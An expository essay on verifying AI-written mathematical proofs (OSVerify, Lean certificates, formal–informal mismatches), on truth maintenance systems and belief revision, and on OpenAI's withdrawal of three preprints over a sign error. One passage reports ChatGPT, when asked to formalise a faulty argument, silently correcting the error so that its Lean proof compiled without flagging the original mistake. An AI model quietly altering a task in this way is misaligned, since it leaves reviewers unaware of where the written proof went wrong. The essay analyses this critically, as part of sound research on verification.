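Chapter 8 determines the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. According to both reports on the chapter, nobody has confirmed an error. One report recommends minor revision, while the other recommends major revision because the text compresses several transitions too much for a reader to verify them independently. Its requests include a fuller account of some approximations that must hold uniformly and of the conditions that certain positivity arguments require.

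Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, with possible gaps in the presentation. They rightly refuse to average the two recommendations, because it is more useful to identify any passage that one reader can follow and another can't.

The critical report doesn't claim that any step is false, so it is a weaker challenge than the withdrawn objection to Chapter 6. But it is more useful to the next specialist because it shows where checking stopped, which is guidance that the debaters who faced obfuscated arguments didn't have.

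A later paper on the same problem works out which shapes reach the maximum volume, but this is a separate task and doesn't confirm the disputed transitions. The Lean certificate for Chapter 8 is more relevant because it supports the theorem even if the written analysis needs repair. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of the compressed arguments elsewhere would still have to check that argument.

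### Errors that machines proposed and experts confirmed

AI systems can produce proofs much faster than specialists can read them at this level. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a system they built to reject as many invalid proofs as possible before an expert sees them, while rejecting very few valid ones.

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from confirming them, on the idea that judging a specific suspected error is easier than searching a long proof for one. A language model first examines the whole proof, then splits it in two, splits the parts again, and looks for possible errors in each piece with the full text still available. The model then classifies each suspected error separately as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this classification several times, and the system rejects the proof if the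 share of "substantial" votes for any one suspected error passes a threshold.

The researchers tested OSVerify on research-level proofs whose validity was already known, using a deliberately weak model. When they allowed at most 5% of valid proofs to be rejected, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 35.9% when the same model voted repeatedly on whole proofs. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert would read about five proofs to find each valid one after OSVerify, about seven after voting, and ten with no filter. However, the test set had only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed just one wrongful rejection, and the rate of wrongful rejections on new papers could be quite different.

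Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints and report that it found mistakes in every one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, adds that experts confirmed a nontrivial mistake in each, and that the main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped to develop OSVerify, so this assessment is not independent. Liu also doesn't say how many suspected errors the experts dismissed, so it is unclear how much time they spent on false alarms.

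This result almost certainly covers different papers from the audit of the ten August results, which would explain why the two seem to contradict each other. Liu cites the eleven under the same reference as the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, three of which it soon withdrew over a sign error. The topics Liu names, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the quantum geometric Langlands programme, are not among the August ten. The standards also differ. A paper can contain a nontrivial mistake and still have no error in its principal result, so both findings could be true even of the same paper.

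AI reviewers can miss errors in AI-written proofs that a more systematic search finds. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, August 2026) proves cases of a conjecture that two families of structures built from an algebra have equally many members of each size. AI systems had produced most of the proofs, which had passed several independent AI reviews. Gaps emerged in the arguments for sizes three and four when GPT-5.6 Sol began translating the paper into Lean. The model then repaired them.

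*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare count of false alarms by an AI judge. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times, which made 1,395 proofs. The judge flagged 29 as wrong. Two of the researchers, who have mathematical training, reviewed every flag, confirmed 26 and rejected three.

All three false alarms concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. As stated, these propositions are only about square numbers, but the proof in the standard English edition also covers cubes. The judge compared the AI's proof with the printed one, found no argument about cubes and reported a missing case. As in Chapter 6, the criticism would have made sense if the judge had checked the proof against the right text.

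The number of errors the judge missed is harder to estimate. It was instructed to give borderline proofs the benefit of the doubt, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. The experts checked a random sample of 18 of the 371 proofs that took a different route from Euclid's and found no errors. If 15% of those 371 had been wrong, a sample of that size would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty. They did not sample the 934 proofs that followed the printed argument more closely.

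| Work checked | How errors came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Reviewers' reports | No surviving confirmed error in a principal result |
| Eleven OpenAI preprints, apparently from October 2026 | OSVerify, then experts | A mistake in each, with main conclusions surviving |
| Enomoto's algebra paper, August 2026 | Translation into Lean | Gaps in the arguments for two sizes, later repaired |
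| 1,395 AI proofs of Euclid's propositions | An AI judge, then two experts | 26 errors confirmed and three alarms rejected |

### Why a conclusion can survive a mistake

After the experts confirmed the 26 errors in the Euclid proofs, Li and colleagues gave the model a summary of each error and had it prove the proposition again, which it did successfully every time. None of these repairs required a change to any other proof, because every proposition was true from the start and later proofs rely on what earlier propositions state, not on how those propositions were proved.

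The concert budget doesn't have this protection, because its mistake is in a result that later lines use. A mathematical paper can have either kind of mistake. If a lemma is true but its proof is faulty, only the proof needs fixing. If the lemma itself has to change, perhaps by gaining a condition, someone must check that the new version is enough in every place that uses it.

Liu describes an error that affected more than one step of an AI-assisted proof. The proof, by Liu and two colleagues, was of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft in twelve rounds of checking. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. Liu doesn't explain how anyone established that there were only three,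 and a reader would need to know that to trust the repair.

Another of Liu's examples shows why a repaired proof needs a fresh check. OSVerify found a major error in a manuscript about two ways of constructing a basis, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that broke the proof. Liu doesn't say whether the repair introduced this error or it was there from the start. Either way, fixing the first error didn't show that the rest of the proof was sound.

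### What Lean locates

Lean found the gaps in Enomoto's paper because a step that looked convincing in prose could not be completed in code. This precisely located a fault that several AI reviewers had missed. But Lean checks only the argument it is given, which may differ from the original if an AI system changed it during translation.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a short example. The claim is that

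*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true. The proof they supplied says that *p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and that both factors are at least zero. The factorisation is wrong, as putting in *x* = 0 shows, since the original expression gives 1 and the factors give −1. The correct version is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square can't be negative and *x* + 1 is at least zero on the stated range.

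When asked to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof that compiles, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was now formally verified, but the written proof still contained its root error, in the factorisation, and nothing in the Lean proof indicated that the error was there.

The request helps explain this, because a system that has to produce code that compiles can succeed by repairing the argument or by finding another one. Lean did the same job in Enomoto's project, but there the written arguments changed too, and only Enomoto's readers learned where the written proof had gone wrong.

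Lean can also accept a proof that assumes too much. Enomoto reports that two days after the first Lean version of his paper was finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses. In the budget, this would be like proving that the concert makes $840 *if* every seat sells, then announcing an $840 profit. Lean would accept the first statement. Further work removed the extra hypotheses, but someone had to compare the two versions to find them.

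One alternative is to keep Lean's structure but write in ordinary English. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. The model then checks each block separately. In their example from a mathematics olympiad, an earlier lemma states that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma takes this to mean that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker flagged the later lemma. Because the rewritten proof doesn't have to compile, the translator has less reason to repair a fault silently. But a language model makes the final judgement, and the translation can still change the proof's meaning.

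### Four derivatives in prose, five in Lean

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on it. According to Liu, the accompanying Lean certificate is about 230,000 lines long.

The written Lemma 8.6 is about recovering a function, N⁻¹F, from its rate of change in a fixed direction, F. Both functions are defined on a two-dimensional surface that repeats in each direction. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its first *m* derivatives using the size of F and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires *m* + 5 derivatives of F.

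The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions break F into waves of different frequencies. To recover the function, they divide the size of each wave by a number that can be very small, which can increase it by up to one power of the frequency *k*.

In the written proof, four extra derivatives guarantee that the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*⁴, and the division leaves 1/*k*³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *k* grows in proportion to *k*, so together they contribute about 1/*k*². The sum over all frequencies is therefore finite, as the lemma requires.

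The Lean proof uses one derivative to compensate for the division. It then applies a general result that makes the waves shrink like 1/*k*⁴, which is faster than necessary, and requires four more derivatives, for a total of five. Bastounis and colleagues found the same requirement in related parts of the code.

None of this shows that the written lemma is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The calculation above suggests that four derivatives are enough. Their objection is that Lean has not checked this written estimate, so the certificate doesn't establish that the estimate is correct. Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, which could wrongly suggest that the theorem is in doubt.

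They found a larger difference in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. They compared the two texts carefully by hand and also used GPT-6 Astra, which identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes when asked about the relevant passage. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. This rules out a method that works for all texts, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its formal counterpart, as they did here.

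The mismatch would matter most if somebody had to correct the paper. If the written lemma turned out to need five derivatives, the theorem would still hold, because the Lean proof already works with five. But whoever corrected the paper would have to find every later estimate that uses the lemma and check whether it has a derivative to spare. The dependencies recorded in the Lean code could omit a written step that needs to change, because they cover only the Lean theorems, some of which are proved differently from the paper.

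## Truth maintenance systems: recording what each conclusion depends on

Anyone who corrects a lemma in a long paper has to search for the later estimates that use it, because written proofs seldom list them. AI researchers had a similar problem in the 1970s. Their programs drew conclusions from guesses, and when a guess failed, the programs had to work out which conclusions to undo. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stored the reasons for each conclusion as the program reached it, so that a computer could undo the conclusions that depended on a failed guess.

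A truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, the program that draws the inferences. According to *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), the system treats each statement as a symbol with no internal structure. It works only from the reasons the problem solver supplies, so it stores a bad inference just as it stores a good one.

### A school trip with two sources

Suppose a problem solver is planning a school trip to a museum on a Monday. It assumes that the museum's website is up to date, that the receptionist who answered the phone was right, and that a bus is free. The website lists Monday opening hours for the museum and its café. The receptionist also said that the museum opens on Mondays, but didn't mention the café.

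| Conclusion | Reasons on record | If the website is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays | The website or the phone call | Stays |
| The trip can go ahead | The museum opens and a bus is free | Stays |
| The café opens on Mondays | The website | Goes |
| Nobody needs a packed lunch | The café opens | Goes |

Doyle's system stores each statement as a node and each reason for it as a justification. A node is "in", meaning the system currently accepts the statement, if it has a valid justification. Otherwise it is "out", which doesn't mean the statement is false.

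A justification has two lists of nodes, an inlist and an outlist. It is valid when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out. The outlist lets the system make assumptions. For example, the justification for "the website is up to date" has an empty inlist and has "the website is out of date" on its outlist, so the system believes the website is up to date until it gets a reason to think otherwise.

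A node may have several justifications, and the system picks one valid justification as its current support. Suppose it picked the website as support for the museum's opening hours, and the teacher then learns that the museum stopped updating the website last year. "The website is up to date" goes out. The system follows the current supports forward, suspends the labels of all four conclusions, and looks for another valid justification for each. The phone call still supports the museum's hours, so the hours and the trip come back in. The café and the lunches have no other support, so they go out. If the phone call had been the current support for the museum's hours, the system would not have suspended the labels of the hours or the trip.

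A path runs from the website to every conclusion in the table, so a person who followed the arrows and withdrew every conclusion downstream would cancel a trip that can go ahead. Doyle's system avoids this mistake because it stores the website and the phone call as separate justifications.

The system withdraws conclusions but doesn't work out new ones. In the concert budget, it could withdraw the $340 hire cost once someone rejected the count of 170 chairs, but the problem solver would have to calculate the new cost of $360.

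### Circular support

Suppose the planner also infers that a guide works on Mondays because the museum is open, and that the museum is open on Mondays because a guide works then. Both inferences are reasonable. But if the website and the receptionist both turn out to be wrong, a program that only checks whether each belief has a believed reason will keep both beliefs indefinitely, because each is the other's reason.

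This is why Doyle's system suspends all affected labels before it restores any. A node can come back in only if a non-circular argument supports it. The formal definition in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) requires an ordering in which every supported statement follows from earlier reasons and statements. No such ordering exists for the museum and the guide once both outside sources are gone.

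Outlists cause other difficulties. If Ann leads the trip unless Ben does, and Ben leads it unless Ann does, there are two acceptable labellings and the system has to choose one. It tries to choose the one closest to its previous labelling. If a reason for believing something applies only when that thing isn't believed, there may be no acceptable labelling. De Kleer points out that loops of this kind can keep the algorithm running forever, and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

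### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Suppose that nobody doubts the website, but a local newspaper reports that the café closes on Mondays. The problem solver assumes the report is accurate and marks the two claims about the café as contradictory. The truth maintenance system traces both claims back through their justifications and finds two assumptions, that the website is up to date and that the newspaper is right. It doesn't reconsider the assumption about the bus, even if the planner made that one most recently. This search is called dependency-directed backtracking.

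The system then picks one of the two assumptions to give up, perhaps that the website is up to date. It adds a justification for "the website is out of date", with the newspaper's accuracy on the inlist. If the newspaper later prints a correction, that justification fails, and the beliefs about the website and the café come back in without any new reasoning. If a contradiction rests only on firm premises, Doyle's system has no assumption to give up and leaves the contradiction in place.

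De Kleer illustrates the savings with a puzzle that has three variables, each either 0 or 1, and requires a slow calculation for each value. Working through all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Undoing the most recent choice after each failure reduces this to 14. A program that stores its results with their dependencies needs only six, one for each value of each variable.

However, backtracking only partly locates the error. The contradiction shows that the website and the newspaper can't both be right, but not which one is wrong.

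### Keeping the alternatives side by side

De Kleer wanted a program to compare rival possibilities without repeatedly switching between them. In his assumption-based version, each conclusion has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows.

| Conclusion | Smallest supporting sets | Sets left without the website |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens on Mondays | {website}, {phone call} | {phone call} |
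| The trip can go ahead | {website, bus}, {phone call, bus} | {phone call, bus} |
| The café opens on Mondays | {website} | None |
| Nobody needs a packed lunch | {website} | None |

The system finds the trip's label by merging one set from each premise, in every possible combination, and then removing any set that contains a smaller one. A second argument for the museum's hours that used both the website and the bus wouldn't change the label, because the website alone is enough.

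To find what still holds without the website, the system only has to look for sets that don't include it. It doesn't have to relabel anything, and the teacher can ask the same question about the phone call right away. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, lists such what-if analysis among the method's advantages.

When the newspaper contradicts the website, the system records {website, newspaper} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. It then removes from the labels every set that contains both. It doesn't have to reject either assumption, so the teacher can compare a plan that trusts the website with one that trusts the newspaper.

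Circular support needs no special treatment here. The guide inherits {website} and {phone call} from the museum. When the system passes these sets back to the museum, they add nothing new, so the process stops. If both sources fail, neither conclusion has a set left.

De Kleer had used similar ideas in a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. The program predicted the circuit's behaviour by assuming that each component worked. When a prediction conflicted with a measurement, the components it relied on became suspects. The program could then choose the most informative measurement to make next.

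A root error may also be in an inference from correct premises. The planner may have wrongly taken the receptionist's correct remark about bank-holiday Mondays to cover every Monday. De Kleer therefore recommends adding an extra assumption to any inference that somebody may want to withdraw. The museum's second supporting set would then contain both the phone call and "the receptionist meant ordinary Mondays". Deleting an inference directly is much harder, because the system may have used it to rule out sets of assumptions. It would then have to restore those sets, which could affect every label.

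### The cost of the records

Doyle (1992) gives upper limits for the time needed to update beliefs after a reason changes. Without outlists, the time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs in the reasons, and usually much more slowly. Outlists can make it grow exponentially.

The assumption-based version can also grow exponentially, because *n* assumptions form 2ⁿ possible sets. De Kleer nevertheless considered it practical with 1,000 assumptions. The system stores only the smallest supporting sets, and one contradictory pair of assumptions rules out every larger set that contains that pair. He argued that a problem seldom requires considering every possible set unless someone designs it to.

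But a problem can be too large long before that point. Suppose a plan needs 20 facts and each has two independent sources. The problem solver supplies only 40 assumptions and 41 inferences, but the plan's label contains 2²⁰ smallest sets of assumptions, more than a million. The alternative sources make the plan safer, but a complete record of its support then takes a lot of memory and computation.

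### Should a belief go when its reason does?

When the teacher learns that the website is out of date, the teacher loses the reason for thinking the café is open on Mondays but doesn't learn that it is closed. Doyle's system withdraws the belief that it is open, in line with the foundations view that people should hold a derived belief only while they have a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence view, the teacher may keep believing the café is open as long as this fits with the teacher's other beliefs.

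The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in *Change in View* (1986). He held that people are entitled to keep a belief "in the absence of a special reason not to". He argued from psychology that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, so they can't be expected to drop it when the original reason fails.

*The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors, 2011; first published in 1990) compares the two views. Doyle quotes its objection that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". Gärdenfors also argued that keeping track would rarely be useful, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

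Gärdenfors had already worked with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson on a formal theory of belief change. It was published in 1985 and is known as AGM, after their initials. AGM treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, usually including everything that follows from them. Expansion adds a sentence. Contraction removes one without asserting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Revision adds a sentence while keeping the set consistent. For example, the teacher revises by first removing "the café is open" and then adding "the café is closed".

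There are usually several ways to remove a belief, so AGM sets conditions that any reasonable method should meet. One of them, recovery, applies when a person removes a belief α from a set *K* and later adds it back. It requires the person to regain everything they believed at the start:

*K* ⊆ (*K* − α) + α

Recovery is meant to ensure that contraction loses as little as possible, but Sven Ove Hansson gave a well-known counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, the reader must then believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the new source mentioned neither.

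This happens because the reader's original beliefs included "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having had a son. Recovery requires the reader to keep this conditional after rejecting the book, even though the book was the only reason to believe it. A truth maintenance system avoids the problem by recording that the beliefs about the son and the daughter, and the conditional, all depended on the book, so the new source restores only the belief that she had a child.

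Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, object more generally that a theory of belief change needs the arguments behind the beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations. Gärdenfors thought AGM could supply much of this information by ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, his term for how reluctant a person would be to give them up.

Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing a hat. "It is raining or Oscar is wearing a hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing a hat" together imply that it is raining, so someone who stops believing it is raining must give up at least one of them. They can still believe Oscar is wearing a hat if they give up only the second statement, but giving up the first means giving up that belief too. The ranking therefore shows whether the rain was the reason for believing in the hat. But Doyle notes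 that one proposed definition of a reason along these lines allows three beliefs to be circular reasons for one another, which Doyle's own system was designed to prevent.

Doyle also answers the complaint about how much work it takes to keep reasons. Gärdenfors never compared this with the work of keeping a ranking, which may need an update every time someone draws a new inference. If the ranking captured all the information in the reasons, updating it should take roughly as much work as keeping the reasons. The mathematical difference between the two views may also be small. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves them equivalent, although equivalent theories can still differ greatly in how easy they are for people to use.

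A foundations system can imitate Harman's policy. The planner could add a justification for the café's hours that holds unless somebody has directly challenged them, and it would then keep the belief even after losing the website as support. An overseer can usefully ask whether a particular belief should get this protection. When deciding about packed lunches, the belief about the café's hours probably shouldn't, because checking takes one phone call and a mistake leaves a class hungry.

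### When people keep a belief after its evidence has gone

Harman's argument draws partly on a psychology experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975). Participants read 25 pairs of suicide notes and tried to pick the genuine note in each pair. The experimenters gave each person a score decided in advance, either 24, 17 or 10 right, and then explained that it was fictitious. People who had been given the high score still rated their own ability higher than people given the low score rated theirs. Much of this effect disappeared when the experimenters also explained that such impressions tend to outlast the evidence for them.

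Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) studied a similar effect with reports about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, but they did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections didn't completely remove the influence of the misinformation, but the average remaining effect was small (*r* = −0.05, *p* = 0.045).

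These results support Harman's claim about behaviour better than his explanation of it. In the suicide-note experiment, people had heard their scores shortly before, so they are unlikely to have forgotten where their impression came from. They may instead have thought of other reasons for the score, such as a talent for reading people, and kept believing those reasons after the score was discredited. A truth maintenance system would also keep a belief that had gained an independent reason. But if the score was the only evidence for the talent, people should have given up their belief in the talent too.

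Doyle replies more simply that a reasoning program doesn't have to copy human psychology, and that people may prefer one that reasons differently if it helps them do better. If anything, people's poor memory for reasons is an argument for having a computer store them. The fire experiment also suggests that anyone who withdraws a step should offer a replacement where possible, because readers may otherwise keep using the old one.

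### Dependency records for language models

Several recent systems attach such records to language models. The main difficulty is extracting the dependencies from the ordinary sentences that people and models write, so that a program can follow them.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each statement in a conversation with one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising. A conventional program then updates a map of what each claim depends on. When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links to the claims that depend on it directly, then to the claims that depend on those, until it finds no more.

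Given the true dependencies, this search found the right set of affected steps in all 64 test scenarios. Stopping at the direct dependents gave the right set in only 13. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given a record of about 51,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On this test, the map's main advantages were therefore speed and predictability. A lookup took under a microsecond, even for a conversation with 2,000 turns.

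He and colleagues also tested five models on questions about long conversations, without supplying the dependencies. When a premise had been revised later in the conversation, answers based on the map scored 0.249 out of 1, compared with 0.202 for a system that retrieved relevant passages. When no premise had changed, the scores were almost identical, at 0.347 and 0.353. The map helped with revised premises, as it should have, but most answers to those questions were still poor.

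A larger experiment, in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concerns software agents that remember the results of earlier checks. The paper describes an agent that has to publish a software library. The library passes a security check because the model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Many sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key. The agent's memory still contains "the library passed", which was true when stored, but that record doesn't mention the key.

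The Tether system stores the exact versions that each result relied on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store and marks a passing result as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. The agent then checks that result again. In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary memory published 844 of the 1,364 results (62%) that depended on a failure. With Tether, it published four (0.3%) and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

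Showing the agent the dependency information and letting it draw its own conclusions worked less well, and it published 2.6% of the items that depended on something that had failed. Models may often be able to follow a chain, but an ordinary program that follows stored links does so more reliably. *NAQD-Env* (2026), a test of selective withdrawal, found that three models made at most 6% of the withdrawals they should have made.

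Tether's success depended on recording nearly every link. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. In a harder test, some dependencies came up in separate sessions, and the share of failing items that the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when the record contained the complete chain, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Deliberately removing 10% of the links from the main test similarly raised the share published to 10.5%. Models also missed roughly 10% of premise links in the maths solutions studied by Mukherjee and colleagues.

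*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its own system as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memories. The system replaces "in" and "out" with four states: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. This is a sensible compromise between the foundations and coherence views, because a memory that has lost its support can remain available with a warning. The system also keeps earlier facts. It answered all questions about them correctly, while a simpler method that rewrote old memories answered 42% correctly.

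PACMI made three mistakes on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But this doesn't show that following dependencies caused the improvement, because the system made 11 mistakes without that feature, and the difference from three was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered much more. The researchers also made the test easier by supplying the dependencies, limiting each case to six old memories, and letting the model see up to five entries at a time, including any new evidence.

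None of these three systems handles the museum trip as well as the classical ones do. Tether requires everything a result depends on to pass. This is right for a library that needs all its components, but it would withdraw the museum's hours as soon as the website failed. PACMI would mark the hours as needing verification, even with the phone call still on record. The system by He and colleagues can store the website and the phone call as separate arguments for the same claim, but if the trip's record cites both, losing either one makes the trip fail the check.

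An unnecessary check takes little effort when it is one phone call, and it may be worthwhile for an agent that acts on its conclusions. It takes much more effort when the agent has to redo a long piece of work. *DeepRewind* (2026) applies dependency-based rollback to research agents, whose plans and draft passages may all rest on one early commitment. If an independent source still supports that commitment, the draft may not need to change.

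## One sign error and three withdrawn papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI therefore had to work out which conclusions had lost their support, a task Doyle's system does automatically.

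The release covered 372 problems, with about two manuscripts per problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of it, groups 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families. Papers on the same problem are likely to share lemmas and constructions, so one mistake can easily affect several of them.

### What the sign controlled

One of the withdrawn manuscripts, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. An abelian eightfold is a shape described by polynomial equations, a higher-dimensional relative of the surface of a doughnut. Objects called classes record information about its structure. A class is algebraic if it comes from smaller shapes inside the eightfold that polynomial equations can also describe. According to the Hodge conjecture, every class that passes a certain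 test is algebraic. Weil classes pass the test, but proving that they are algebraic is hard.

The sign affected a count that had to be zero for a classical theorem to apply. Counts of this kind often add some contributions and subtract others. For example, two contributions of 4 give 0 if they have opposite signs, but 8 if they have the same sign, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Every later step would then be unsupported, even if it contained no errors of its own.

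This kind of error is harder to repair than the one in the concert budget, where anyone who corrected the chair count could calculate a new profit. When a theorem's condition fails, the author has to find another argument or give up the conclusion.

### Which results went and which stayed

The table lists the dependency graph's main parts, including an earlier result on six-dimensional shapes of the same type.

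| Part of the argument | What it relies on | After the sign is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The count is zero | The sign | No longer established |
| The classical theorem | Its own proof | Stands, but can't be used here |
| The argument in the first manuscript | The count and the classical theorem | Fails, and OpenAI withdrew the paper |
| The construction | The faulty calculation | Fails |
| The two dependent papers | The construction | Lose their support, and OpenAI withdrew both |
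| The six-dimensional case | A separate, earlier proof | Stands |

The classical theorem stays because the mistake was in claiming that its condition held. The six-dimensional result stays because mathematicians proved it before the release, without using any of the withdrawn papers. A dependent paper could also have stayed if it had included a second proof of its main result that didn't use the construction, just as the museum trip could still go ahead because of the phone call.

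The theorems may still be true despite the withdrawal. Someone who believed on 6 October that Weil classes on these eightfolds were algebraic, purely because of the manuscript, should have gone back to having no opinion on 7 October. Concluding that they are not algebraic would require a counterexample or a proof.

In a human precedent on a closely related problem, Terasoma (2002) withdrew the preprint *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* ten days after posting it, because of a fatal mistake in the proof. The new abstract begins "Please forget our result!!", which in AGM's terms is a request for a contraction.

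### Fourteen more revisions

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an updated citation. OpenAI explained the flaw in each withdrawn paper. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair.

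As with the Euclid proofs, repairing a proof usually affects nothing else, but correcting a statement may affect every paper that relied on the old version. Clarifying an assumption can have the same effect as correcting a statement. If a lemma holds only when some number is positive but doesn't say so, and a later paper used it with a negative number, adding the condition reveals a mistake in the later paper. Even an outdated citation can matter if the cited theorem has since changed.

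The clarified dependencies may mean that some manuscripts did not state clearly what they relied on when OpenAI released them, which would have made it harder to be sure that only two papers used the faulty construction. Xena still counted three retractions on 12 November, which is mildly reassuring. But experts have also confirmed mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, apparently from the same release, so there may be more withdrawals or revisions after the 17 that OpenAI made in the first days.

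It is unclear who found the sign error. If an outside reader spotted it within a day, among 722 manuscripts, publishing them attracted valuable scrutiny. If OpenAI found it with its own check, that raises the question of why it didn't run the check before the release.

### How much of the release had Lean code

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Around 290 of the 719 remaining papers do, but some of that code doesn't state the main theorem, so Lean could have checked the main result in only about a third of the 719. The repository's introduction had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as *OpenAI Math Collection* notes.

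The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean code protects a paper. All three came from the same error, and by Xena's figures about 55% of the papers had no code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed in a paper without code.

The way Lean works is a much better reason to expect protection. Xena gives the example of someone who writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but forgets that Lean's natural numbers include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement, but no proof of it will compile. Likewise, no proof of the false claim about the count would have compiled, provided that whoever translated the argument into Lean left the claim unchanged.

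### How a Lean library carries a change

Each file in a Lean library names the files it imports, and the build software uses these imports as a rough dependency graph. When someone changes a lemma, the software normally recompiles the file containing it and every file that imports that file, directly or indirectly. Lean then rechecks the proofs in all of these files.

Suppose an author needs a lemma about whole numbers: if *a* × *b* = *a* × *c*, then *b* = *c*. The author plans to prove it later and writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a "sorry" in a lemma lets through everything built on it. Lean issues a warning but still compiles the later theorems.

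When the author finally tries to prove the lemma, it turns out to be false for *a* = 0, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. The author adds the condition that *a* is not zero, proves the corrected lemma and rebuilds the library.

| Theorem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uses the lemma with *a* = 2 | Fails until someone supplies a proof that 2 is not 0 |
| Uses the lemma for every *a* | Fails, and may need the new condition in its own statement |
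| Is in a file that imports the lemma but doesn't use it | Lean checks it again, and it passes unchanged |
| Is in a file that doesn't import the lemma | Lean doesn't need to check it |

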